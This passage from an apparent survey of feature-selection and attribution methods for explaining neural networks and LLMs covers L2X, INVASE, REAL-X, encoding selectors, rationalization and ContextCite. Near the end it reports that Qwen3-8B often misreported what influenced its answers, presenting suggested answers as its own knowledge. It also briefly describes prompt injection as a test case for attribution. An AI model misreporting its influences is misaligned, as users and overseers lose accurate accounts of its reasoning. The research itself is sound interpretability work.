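Mask optimization needs only gradients, so it also works on vision transformers, but the replacement for the masked pixels may need to change. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) found that plain backgrounds seemed to be uninformative for a ResNet-101, so black, white and average-coloured ones all worked. For a vision transformer, the same backgrounds often seemed to act as evidence for particular classes, and a blurred copy of the image was needed instead. Jain and colleagues had found that blacked-out squares affected the transformer less than the ResNet. Large plain backgrounds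 and scattered squares may have different effects, so a replacement that works for one kind of mask needs testing again for another.

Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Extremal Contours*, guard against adversarial masks by optimizing an outline instead of pixels. The outline has a movable centre, and its distance from the centre at each angle is a constant plus K waves, so only 2K + 3 numbers describe it. It always encloses one smooth region without holes. They maximize the similarity between the network's internal features for the full image and for the preserved region, and minimize the similarity between those for the full image and for the image with the region deleted. In their example, nine starting positions all led to the same object, but they note that starts far from the evidence are more likely to get stuck.

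They compared the outline with the masks of Fong and colleagues on 100 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained without labels:

| Network | Measure | Extremal perturbations | Extremal contours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | share of attribution on the labelled object | 0.806 | 0.779 |
| ResNet-50 | faithfulness score | 0.091 | 0.050 |
| Vision transformer | share of attribution on the labelled object | 0.758 | 0.814 |
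| Vision transformer | faithfulness score | −0.052 | 0.045 |

The outline did better on the transformer and worse on the ResNet. Its high share on the object is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a single rounded region tends to fit a single object regardless of what the network uses. The faithfulness scores, which compare the importance of regions with the effect of removing them, are close to zero for both methods. The outline also fits long, thin objects badly, so it would be a poor choice for retinal vessels.

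*DD-CAM* (2026) returns to keeping or removing each image patch entirely, without partial mask values. It looks for a minimal set of patches that preserves the prediction, using delta debugging, a software-testing technique that repeatedly cuts down an input while checking that a failure still occurs. For a transformer, it removes patch tokens just before the last block and stores the earlier computation, so each test runs only the end of the network. But by the last block, every token already contains information from the rest of the image, so finding tokens that preserve the prediction doesn't show that their patches of pixels alone would preserve it.

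## Training a network to choose the features

Mask optimization starts from scratch for every input. A selector is a network trained on many inputs to output a mask for any input. Training it takes many model evaluations, but each later explanation takes only one forward pass. *Have We Learned to Explain?* calls such methods amortized because one training run serves every later explanation. PGExplainer trains a selector for the edges of graphs.

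The selector can choose the wrong features because it doesn't test any subsets on the input it is explaining. It predicts which features will work based on what worked on its training inputs.

### Learning to explain

Chen and colleagues call their method L2X. It keeps k features of every input and chooses them to maximize mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

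I(X_S; Y) = E[log( p(x_S, y) / (p(x_S) p(y)) )]

Here X_S is the kept features and Y is a label drawn from the model's predicted probabilities. The mutual information is zero if the kept features and the label are independent. It equals E[log P(Y | X_S)] plus a constant that doesn't depend on the selection, so L2X looks for features that can predict the model's output.

P(Y | X_S) is the model's average output over all inputs that share the kept values, and computing it for every subset is infeasible. L2X therefore trains a second network, the predictor Q, to approximate it. For any Q,

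E[log Q(Y | X_S)] ≤ E[log P(Y | X_S)]

and the two sides are equal only when Q matches P. The left side is called a variational lower bound. L2X trains the selector and the predictor together to raise it. One predictor handles all subsets, with zeros in place of the removed features. Covert and colleagues point out that the information-theoretic interpretation holds only if the predictor really has learned the conditional distribution.

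For a single input, the objective is Σ P(y | x) log Q(y | x_S), summed over the labels. Suppose the predictor returns the score the invented model gives when all but the selected words are deleted. The full review scores 0.9, and so does the pair "excellent" and "cheap", so keeping that pair gives 0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1, or −0.33. Keeping "excellent" and "superb" gives −0.44. A pair for which the predictor returned 0.99 would give −0.47, because the objective is highest when the predictor's output matches the model's score for the full review, not when the predictor's score is highest.

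### Passing gradients through a discrete choice

Gradient descent can't adjust a yes-or-no choice directly, so L2X uses the Gumbel-softmax trick. Suppose the selector gives "excellent", "superb" and "cheap" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For each word, we draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, compute the noise −log(−log u), and add it to the log of the word's probability. Each word then has the highest total with exactly the probability the selector gave it. If the draws are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the totals are −0.88, 0.30 and −1.24, so "superb" is selected.

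A small change in the probabilities usually leaves the winner the same, so picking the winner gives no useful gradient. The trick replaces it with

C_i = exp(t_i/τ) / Σ exp(t_j/τ)

where t_i is the total for word i and τ is a temperature. At a temperature of 1, the three words get 0.20, 0.66 and 0.14. At 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used, "superb" gets more than 0.999. The mask is then close to a real choice, but it still varies smoothly with the selector's weights.

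To keep k features, L2X draws k of these vectors independently and takes the largest value for each feature. Two draws can pick the same feature, so a sample may keep fewer than k. After training, L2X drops the noise and keeps the k features with the highest weights.

That last step can bring back the problem with synonyms. With k = 2 and the same predictor as before, two draws can give a synonym and "cheap" (0.9), only synonyms (0.7), or "cheap" twice (0.3). The objective is highest when "excellent" and "superb" have a combined probability of about 0.87 and "cheap" has 0.13. How the selector divides the 0.87 between the synonyms doesn't change the objective, so training doesn't favor any particular division. The top two words are the right pair if nearly all of it goes to "excellent", but they are the two synonyms if it is divided evenly.

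L2X did well in its original tests. Chen and colleagues used it to select ten words from each movie review in a set averaging 231 words per review. Over 90% of the time, the network being explained gave the ten words the same label as the full review. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the network on 84.4% of reviews, slightly above the 83.3% for people who read the whole review. The 84.4% excludes reviews that seemed neutral from the selected words, so it probably overstates how well L2X did. On 10,000 synthetic inputs, L2X was much faster than LIME or Kernel SHAP, even including training time.

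### Letting the number of features vary

A fixed k doesn't suit data where some inputs need more features than others. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) trains a selector that can keep a different number of features for each input. The selector gives each feature its own probability of being kept, and the objective subtracts a penalty λ for each feature kept.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the predictor again returns the invented model's scores. In the full review, adding "cheap" to "excellent" raises the objective by 0.12 before the penalty, so the best selector keeps both. Now take a review that scores 0.3, in which "cheap" is the only word that matters. Keeping "cheap" raises the objective by 0.15 and no other word adds anything, so the best selector keeps only that word, whereas L2X with k = 2 is designed to select a second word as well.

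INVASE draws yes-or-no masks during training instead of smoothing them. A third network, the baseline, predicts the label from the full input, and the selector learns from the difference between the predictor's result and the baseline's. Subtracting the baseline makes the gradient estimates less noisy without changing the objective's best solution. Vo and colleagues also avoid a preset k during training, because they consider L2X and similar methods too sensitive to its value.

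L2X and INVASE both train a new predictor, but Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2021), in *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation*, train the selector through the original model. They look for necessary features, the k image patches whose removal most damages the model's prediction, and then test whether those patches are also sufficient. On small photographs of birds and trucks, the model kept its label 60% of the time when it received 20% of the pixels, compared with 51% for L2X, neither much better than guessing between two classes.

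### Learning a ranking for every subset size

Møller and colleagues also use the original model, frozen. Their neural explanation mask (NEM) framework attaches a masking network to the model's internal layers. Earlier versions output one set of important pixels and needed a setting for the trade-off between accuracy and the size of the set. The new version, Ra-NEM, ranks all the pixels and doesn't need that setting.

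Ra-NEM trains on the area under the insertion curve. With d features, this is the average class score as they return in ranked order:

area = (1/d) Σ s(x_top-k), for k from 1 to d

Computing the area exactly for a photograph would take 50,176 evaluations per training step, but the score at a randomly drawn k equals the area on average. Møller and colleagues therefore draw six values of k for each image and train the masking network to raise the class score of the top k pixels for each value.

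L2X's sampler would be too slow here, because keeping 10,000 pixels would take 10,000 vectors of 50,176 numbers each. The Gumbel top-k trick adds noise to each feature's score once and keeps the k highest totals. This takes a single sort and gives the same distribution as drawing k features one after another without replacement. The model receives a mask of exact zeros and ones, but the gradient is computed as if each mask value were a smooth function of the gap between that pixel's total and the total at the cutoff.

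Sampling without replacement also helps with the synonyms. If "excellent" scores far above "cheap", and "cheap" far above "superb", the sample is nearly always the best single word ("excellent") when k is 1 and the best pair ("excellent" and "cheap") when k is 2.

But Ra-NEM still produces a single ranking, so it has the same trouble as the top-k rule with words that work only in combination. It needs the best subset of each size to contain the best subset of every smaller size. Møller and colleagues call this condition monotonicity and accept that it is unrealistic for many models.

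Møller and colleagues tested Ra-NEM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The scores below are the insertion area minus the deletion area:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | Vision transformer | Average seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.092 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 12.8 |
| Extremal perturbations, 10% area | 0.436 | 0.251 | 0.474 | 0.384 | 4.7 |
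| NEMt, an earlier version | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.304 | 0.443 | 0.005 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.004 |

Ra-NEM had the highest score on three of the four networks, although its lead over RISE on ResNet-50 was not statistically significant. On the fourth, VGG16, it ranked fifth of nine methods. Møller and colleagues suspect that other methods sometimes score higher because most of them work on the input directly, while Ra-NEM only predicts the explanation.

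Training took about 12 to 16 minutes per network. For ResNet-50, RISE takes 9.2 seconds per image, so Ra-NEM is faster overall, including training, after 76 images. Integrated gradients takes only 0.046 seconds per image, so Ra-NEM is faster than it only after about 16,000 images.

The comparison favours Ra-NEM because it is trained directly on insertion area. Another test blanked out pixels until the predicted class changed. On ResNet-50 this took 16.8% of the image with Ra-NEM's ranking, 24.2% with RISE and 31.3% with integrated gradients. This is some evidence that Ra-NEM's advantage isn't confined to one measure, though Ra-NEM was also trained with blanked-out pixels.

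Møller and colleagues also randomized the weights of the explained models, and Ra-NEM's rankings changed almost completely. They conclude that the rankings depend on the model and aren't just outlines of objects. The test is weak for this kind of method, because the masking network takes its input from the model's internal layers. Randomizing those layers would probably change the masking network's output whatever it had learned.

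The paper further claims that optimizing the insertion area also optimizes the deletion area. Its formula for deletion keeps the d − i highest-ranked features after i removals. The formula therefore removes the lowest-ranked features first, which gives the insertion curve in reverse. The equivalence doesn't hold for the usual deletion curve, which removes the highest-ranked features first.

In the review, ranking the words "excellent", "cheap", "superb" gives insertion scores of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9. Swapping the last two words gives 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, which is worse. But the swapped ranking does better on deletion, where lower scores are better. Deleting words from the top gives 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, compared with 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 for the original ranking. Ra-NEM never removes the top-ranked features during training, so its derivation doesn't guarantee a good result on the usual deletion curve.

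### When the selection encodes the prediction

Suppose a selector keeps the top-left pixel of every cat photograph and the top-right pixel of every dog photograph. A predictor trained alongside it can learn to identify the class from the pixel's position, whatever its colour. The position encodes the selector's prediction of the class, as the commas and full stops did in the earlier example of a text classifier with a built-in selector.

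*Have We Learned to Explain?* proves that joint training favours such codes. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and each extra feature is penalized, the best solution keeps at most one feature per input. When the input leaves the label uncertain, different combinations of features can encode different probabilities.

The paper's authors, Jethani and colleagues, showed this on handwritten digits. L2X classified them with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. To detect the code, they trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images with pixels removed at random. Random removal is independent of the image, so EVAL-X can't learn to associate positions with classes. They then gave EVAL-X the pixels that each selector had kept:

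| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to guessing. But EVAL-X trained on images with about half of their 784 pixels, so an image with a single pixel is very different from its training images. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models for each subset of features and got similar results, but nobody could run that check on every subset of 784 pixels. This mismatch hardly matters for L2X, since one pixel can't identify a digit, but it makes the intermediate scores less certain.

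REAL-X, their remedy, also trains the predictor on random subsets, and trains the selector to find small subsets from which that predictor does well. The predictor can't adapt to the selector, so the selector gains nothing by encoding the prediction in the positions it selects. Two radiologists ranked four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays by whether they contained enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57. This shows that the selected regions made medical sense, but not that the explanations were faithful.

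### The missing switch

Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to the patient's risk of death, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector can use troponin to decide which image to keep and then leave troponin out of the explanation.

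On three synthetic datasets with such a switch, L2X selected the switch for 24% to 62% of inputs, INVASE for 38% to 47%, and REAL-X for all of them. But REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE, and these made up as much as 10.7% of its selections.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers both the hidden switch and the pixel code. A selector encodes if, once we know the values of the kept features, learning that the selector chose them changes the probability of the label:

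P(y | x_S, selector chose S) ≠ P(y | x_S)

The paper's main example has two random bits and a random switch. With probability 0.9, the label equals the first bit when the switch is on and the second bit when it is off. The selector keeps the bit that the label depends on and never the switch. If we know only that the first bit is 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.7, the average of 0.9 (switch on) and 0.5 (switch off). If we also know that the selector chose this bit, we can infer that the switch is on, and the probability rises to 0.9. The selector therefore encodes, meaning that its choice of bit gives information about the label beyond the bit's value.

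### What the detectors miss

Two older measures, ROAR and FRESH, train a new model on the features that the explanation leaves out. Puli and colleagues prove that both give this selector the best possible score, because it leaves out only the switch and the irrelevant bit, which can't predict the label.

EVAL-X does better, but it can still give an encoding selector the best score when explanations must be short. Its score here is the average log probability of the true label given only the kept values. With a limit of one feature, the encoding selector gets −0.44, while always keeping the first bit gets −0.61 and always keeping the switch gets −0.69. If explanations can contain two features, keeping the switch and the relevant bit gets −0.33, and that selector doesn't encode. Puli and colleagues prove that, in general, a selector with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes, but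 the one-feature limit puts that score out of reach here. This is a serious limitation because people usually want short explanations, and it also applies to REAL-X, which trains its selector on a similar score.

A selector can also encode with words that look like reasonable evidence. Puli and colleagues describe the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." The selector identifies the review as negative from "not great", then keeps "terrible" because that word is a stronger sign of a negative review, even though it describes the day rather than the movie.

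*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) deliberately exploits this weakness. For each movie review, the researchers chose words by how strongly they are associated with particular labels, using nothing from the model except its predicted label. With ten words per review, EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy, above the cutoff for detecting encoding.

Puli and colleagues propose measuring encoding as the mutual information between the label and the selector's choice of features, given the values of those features. This is zero for a selector that doesn't encode and about 0.10 for the one with the hidden switch. They use this measure in a score called STRIPE-X and prove that the score ranks every selector that doesn't encode above every one that does. They also use the score to detect encoding in explanations that a large language model wrote for the sentiment of movie reviews.

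Under that guarantee, a selector that always keeps the same blank corner of an image must rank above a mostly informative selector that encodes a little, because the first one doesn't encode. Users therefore also need to check how well the kept values predict the label. Nobody can detect encoding from a single explanation, because it is defined over a selector's choices on many inputs.

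## Selecting words and passages

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) trained a selector and a predictor together on text before L2X and INVASE. The selector keeps a few words of a beer review, called a rationale, and the predictor estimates the reviewer's rating from those words alone. The training data include ratings but no examples of good rationales, so the selector learns only from the predictor's errors and two penalties.

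### Short phrases that predict a rating

Let z_t be 1 if the selector keeps word t and 0 if it removes it, and let y be the true rating. The cost of a selection is

cost(z) = (prediction − y)² + λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|

The λ₁ term penalizes each kept word. The λ₂ term penalizes each switch between keeping and removing words, so it favours phrases over scattered words. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ for the beer reviews. Keeping two adjacent words in the middle of a review then adds a penalty of 2λ₁ + 2λ₂, or 6λ₁, while keeping two words that are not adjacent adds 2λ₁ + 4λ₂, or 10λ₁.

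Training minimizes the average cost over the selector's random choices. A long review has too many possible selections to add up, so Lei and colleagues sample a few and estimate the gradient with a method called REINFORCE:

gradient = E[cost(z) × ∂ log p(z | x)/∂θ]

Here p(z | x) is the probability that the selector makes selection z, and θ denotes the selector's weights. Suppose the selector keeps a single word with probability p = 0.5, and the cost is 0.2 with the word and 0.6 without it. The true gradient of the average cost with respect to p is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. A sample that keeps the word gives an estimate of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and a sample that removes it gives −0.6/0.5 = −1.2. These average to −0.4, but the first has the wrong sign. Subtracting the average cost of 0.4 before multiplying would make both estimates −0.4, and Lei and colleagues suggest techniques of this kind as an improvement.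 *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) instead trained the same model with the Gumbel trick, to make training faster and more stable.

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replace the yes-or-no draw with a distribution they call HardKuma. It produces exact zeros and ones but still lets gradients through. The selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b, for each word, and sampling takes three steps:

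1. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), which also lies between 0 and 1.
2. Stretch the range slightly, for example to run from −0.1 to 1.1, with t = 1.2k − 0.1.
3. Set negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

If a and b are both 0.5, draws of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give mask values of 0, 0.575 and 1. About 16% of all draws give exactly 0 and 21% give exactly 1.

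The probability of an exact zero has a simple formula, so training can compute the expected number of kept words without sampling. Bastings and colleagues use this to set a target, such as keeping 10% of the text, and training adjusts the penalty until the selector meets it. However, the trained model can still give a word a partial value, so the predictor may receive a weakened version of a word that the explanation lists as kept.

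Both groups evaluated the rationales on about 1,000 reviews in which people had marked the sentences about each aspect of the beer. The table gives the percentage of kept words that were in the sentences marked for the relevant aspect. Every method kept 13% or 14% of the words for appearance and 7% for the other aspects.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, highest-weighted words | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
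| Attention weights, top-k | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Lei and colleagues | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| Bastings and colleagues | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

This tests whether the selected words are on the right topic, since any word in the right sentence counts as correct. The result also depended on how the training data was chosen. Ratings for different aspects of a beer had an average correlation of 63.5%, so words about taste could have predicted the rating for smell. Lei and colleagues therefore trained on reviews chosen to make the ratings less correlated.

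Keeping fewer words can reduce accuracy. On the five-class version of SST, HardKuma was 45.8% accurate with about 40% of the words, compared with 42.2% for the sampling method of Lei and colleagues and 47.4% for a classifier that received the full text.

Treviso and Martins use an attention function that gives many words a weight of exactly zero, which avoids the need for sampling. The words with non-zero weights are the explanation. On the two-class version of SST, this classifier was 86.27% accurate, about the same as one with ordinary attention. But the weights apply to the network's internal states, and in a recurrent network the state at one word also contains information about other words, so a word with zero weight can still affect the prediction. This can't happen if the predictor never receives the word.

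### When the predictor learns from bad choices

Early in training, the selector's choices are close to random, and the predictor fits whatever words it receives. Suppose half the reviews are positive and, by chance, the selector keeps only a full stop in 70% of the positive reviews and 30% of the negative ones, and nothing in the rest. The predictor learns to give a positive label a probability of 0.7 when it receives a full stop. It has never received the word "excellent", so it might give a positive label a probability of only 0.5 for that word.

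In a positive review, the log loss is now 0.36 if the selector keeps the full stop and 0.69 if it keeps "excellent". The selector therefore keeps the full stop more often in positive reviews. This makes the full stop a better cue, so the predictor relies on it more. Researchers call this degeneration. It is a form of encoding, but it can arise from an accident early in training even when a sensible rationale would have given an equally low loss.

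*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) gives a similar example from hotel reviews. Even when full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews, the selector can create a correlation between full stops and sentiment through its own choices, so cleaning the dataset would not remove it.

*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) found that degeneration was more severe when the selector and predictor were pre-trained language models. It also examined cases in which the predictor predicted accurately from meaningless words, which trains the selector to keep choosing them.

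Several remedies change the training. The standard objective maximizes the mutual information between the label and the kept words. A full stop that appears only in the rationales of positive reviews has high mutual information with the label, so this objective does not penalize keeping it. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) proposes replacing the objective with one based on which parts of the input the network uses. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) proposes a self-training procedure that is differentiable end to end.

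Treviso and Martins, who also train a selector jointly with a simple classifier, prevent the selector from keeping stopwords (very common words such as "the"). By the end of training, they also give the selector the label it has to communicate in only 20% of cases. These rules block the easiest codes, but the selector can still encode its own guess with ordinary words. REAL-X addresses the cause more directly, because its predictor can't adapt to the selector's early mistakes.

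### Questions reduced to one word

A model trained on complete texts has no selector to adapt to, but it can still make confident predictions from meaningless words. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* with input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word and stops before the prediction changes. It estimates a word's importance as the dot product of the word's embedding and the gradient of the class score. A beam search tries several removals at each step to find shorter inputs.

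One model answered questions about a passage on the inventor Nikola Tesla. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", it correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. After input reduction cut the question to "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

Feng and colleagues tested three tasks: answering questions about passages (SQuAD), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and answering questions about images (VQA). They shortened only the question or the second sentence and left the passage, first sentence or image intact. The average length fell to 2.3 words on SQuAD, 1.5 on SNLI and 2.3 on VQA. People did much worse with most of the shortened inputs, although the model's predictions were the same as before:

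| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced | Reduced, after retraining the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

They conclude that neural networks are overconfident on inputs unlike their training data, so a high class score doesn't show that the remaining words are good evidence. In one example, the first word removed from "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" was "Broncos". The passage described where both teams practised, so nobody could answer the question without that word, but the model's confidence hardly changed. Here, the gradient correctly showed that the model was ignoring an essential word.

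In other examples, removing unimportant words sharply changed the importance scores. The word "advertisement" went from most to least important in a single step. A word's importance score in the full question may therefore be a poor guide to its importance in a shortened version.

The remedy was to fine-tune the models to be as uncertain as possible on reduced inputs while still predicting correctly on normal ones. Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed, and the average reduced SQuAD question grew to 5.0 words. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", and the model's confidence was 0.52. Fine-tuning on texts with words removed at random didn't have this effect.

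The models may instead have learned real patterns in the datasets, and some of the evidence fits this explanation. People who saw the shortened SNLI sentences averaged 47% accuracy across the three labels, compared with 33% for guessing, so the sentences kept some information. When Feng and colleagues gave reduced SNLI inputs to a model with a different architecture, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, which would be surprising if the predictions depended only on one network's random initial weights. SNLI is known to contain such patterns, since a model can learn to predict many of its labels from the second sentence alone. The word left after reduction might then faithfully explain a model that uses a bad cue.

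### Which passages led to a generated answer

A large language model usually returns text instead of a label, often after receiving articles or search results along with the question. The features are then the sentences or documents in the prompt, and the probability that the model generates its original response can serve as the class score. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens. Computing it for a shortened prompt takes one forward pass, because the response is already written.

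*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes passages that caused a model's statement from passages that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and therefore makes a false claim, the misread sentence caused the claim, but no passage supports it. Citations that a model writes itself are usually meant to show support, so they may not identify the passages the model used.

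ContextCite looks for causes, in five steps:

1. Split the supplied text into sentences.
2. Draw n random subsets of the sentences, with each sentence kept with probability 1/2, and delete the others.
3. For each subset, compute the probability p that the model would generate the original response.
4. Convert p to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and therefore suits a linear model better. When p is small, this is almost the same as log p.
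5. Fit a linear model with Lasso to predict these values from which sentences were kept. Its weights are the sentences' scores.

ContextCite's method is close to LIME without the distance weights. It explains one statement in a longer response using the probability of that statement given the prompt and the response up to that point.

In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 subsets were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, but Lasso can do well if most weights are zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that only a few sentences usually affected a given statement. In this example, two sentences mattered, and their effects roughly added up.

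Tests of ContextCite used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on two question-answering datasets and one of news summaries, with up to 1,000 examples from each. One measure was how far the response's log-probability fell when the top-ranked sentences were removed. The other was how well the scores predicted the effect of random deletions. This second measure favored ContextCite, which fits its scores to random deletions. With 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. Attention weights did nearly as well with Llama but poorly with Phi-3-mini.

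Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite's scores on prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in the supplied text to hijack the response. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. In another experiment, they kept only the top-ranked sentences and asked Llama to answer again, which improved its answers on both datasets they tried. This doesn't show that those sentences were sufficient for the original response, because the new answers were different.

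Repeated information causes the same problem as synonyms. Suppose a prompt has three passages, A, B and C, where A and B state the same fact, and the response's probability follows the invented review's table. Fitting all eight subsets without Lasso's penalty gives A and B a score of 1.52 each and C a score of 1.35. Keeping the top two passages, A and B, gives the response a probability of 0.7, while keeping A and C would give 0.9. Search results often repeat each other, so this could easily happen in practice.

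### Reducing the cost of leaving passages out

The simplest way to score a passage is to remove it and measure the fall in the response's log-probability. This leave-one-out score takes one forward pass per passage plus one for the full prompt. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine several ways to make it cheaper:

- **Caching:** Language models process text from left to right, so removing a passage doesn't affect the computation for anything before it. Reusing that computation saves about half the work in theory and made the method about 1.6 times faster in practice.
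- **Hierarchy:** Remove whole paragraphs first, keep the highest-scored ones, and then remove sentences only from those. With ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, scoring every sentence takes 101 passes. Keeping the best two paragraphs takes 11 passes on the long text and 21 on a text a fifth as long, roughly the work of 15 long passes.
- **Smaller models:** Let a small model from the same family compute the probability of the large model's response. The scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one, and a 1-billion-parameter model still reached 0.88. The small model can also just discard unpromising passages, and the large model can score the rest.

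Together, these made leave-one-out scoring more than 300 times faster, so that attributing a response took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. AttriBoT also matched ContextCite's accuracy with orders of magnitude less computation. But the comparison favours AttriBoT, because Liu and colleagues measured accuracy by how well a method recovered the passages with the highest leave-one-out scores. ContextCite instead estimates a passage's average effect across many subsets of passages, which can differ from its leave-one-out score.

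Leave-one-out scoring also handles repetition worse. In the example above, A and B each get a score of zero, as the synonyms did. If they are in different paragraphs, the hierarchical version may discard both before it examines any sentences. Using a smaller model adds another risk, since the scores describe how the smaller model responds to the prompt. A correlation of 0.94 suggests the difference is usually small, but the scores can still be wrong for a particular response.

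### Passages that work together

When a question requires facts from several documents, a single score per document can't show which documents the model combined. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although the praise comes from the two words together.

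Testing all combinations quickly becomes impossible. A text with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. SPEX instead assumes that only a few combinations matter and that each is small. It describes the model's output as a sum of terms:

f(m) = Σ F(K) × (−1)^(number of features in K that m keeps)

Here m is a mask of zeros and ones, K is a set of features, and F(K) is the strength of that set's effect. This is a Fourier transform for yes-or-no inputs. Suppose a simplified model outputs 1 when its input contains both "never" and "fails", or neither word, and −1 when it contains only one. The term for the pair then has strength 1 and every other term is zero, so the pair accounts for the entire output.

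Kang and colleagues choose masks so that, as far as possible, each group of measurements contains only one strong term. They then shift the masks by switching a chosen set of features from kept to removed or the reverse. The term changes sign if the shift switches an odd number of its features. For example, the pair's term changes sign when "never" is switched alone, but not when both words are switched. The pattern of sign changes across many shifts identifies the features in the term. SPEX takes its shifts from an error-correcting code, which is designed to recover messages sent over noisy lines, so it can identify the right set even if some signs are wrong.

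In the experiments, SPEX used about 3,840 × log₂ n masks for n features, or roughly 38,000 for 1,000 features. This is far fewer than the number of possible pairs, but far more than ContextCite's 32 to 256 masks. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% better than methods that score each feature separately at predicting how the model would respond to random masks. On HotpotQA, where questions need facts from more than one article, the combinations SPEX found also agreed with the sentences people had marked as necessary.

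*ProxySPEX* (2025) needs about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX. It fits boosted decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs, then extracts the important combinations from the trees. This works because the combinations tend to be hierarchical: when three features matter together, some of the pairs and single features among them usually matter too. Trees find such combinations easily because they add one feature at a time. An interaction like the one in the simplified "never fails" model, where neither word has an average effect alone, would be harder to find.

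### Answers that follow a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which makes it harder to attribute the answer to parts of the prompt. Suppose the model copies a date from a document into its reasoning and then uses it in the answer. If we delete the document but keep the reasoning, the answer remains just as likely, so the document gets a score near zero. ContextCite has this problem when it explains a single statement, because it holds the earlier part of the response fixed. Scoring the reasoning and answer together avoids this problem, but the score then also includes the document's effect on every other step. Generating new reasoning for each shortened prompt would measure the effect on the answer directly, but it takes much longer, and the reasoning may vary by chance each time.

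*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) attributes a model's output to parts of its reasoning. The method, AttriCoT, divides one chain of thought into units and estimates how much each unit affects the log-probability of later ones. The number of forward passes grows in proportion to the number of units. When the researchers altered the reasoning, on five datasets and four reasoning models, AttriCoT's scores matched the models' behaviour better than those of the alternatives. In principle, one could trace an answer back through the reasoning to the prompt, but errors could accumulate at each step.

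Another approach is to train the model to report what influenced it. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests this with prompts that contain a suggested answer. Its method, CREDIT, trains a model to state whether the suggestion influenced its answer, using counterfactual labels, which are based on what the model would have answered otherwise. Models trained with shuffled labels did no better than chance, so the improvement came from the correct labels and not from practice at writing such statements.

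Qwen3-8B's reports were still often wrong, with errors in 339 of 2,121 scored responses (16%) across user suggestions and five other types of influence. In 32 of 50 omissions, the model presented the influenced answer as its own knowledge. When its reasoning included a draft of the report, the final version contradicted the draft 26% of the time. Such a report takes much less compute than dozens of forward passes, but checking it still requires changing the prompt and running the model again.

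## Selecting edges, nodes and subgraphs in graphs

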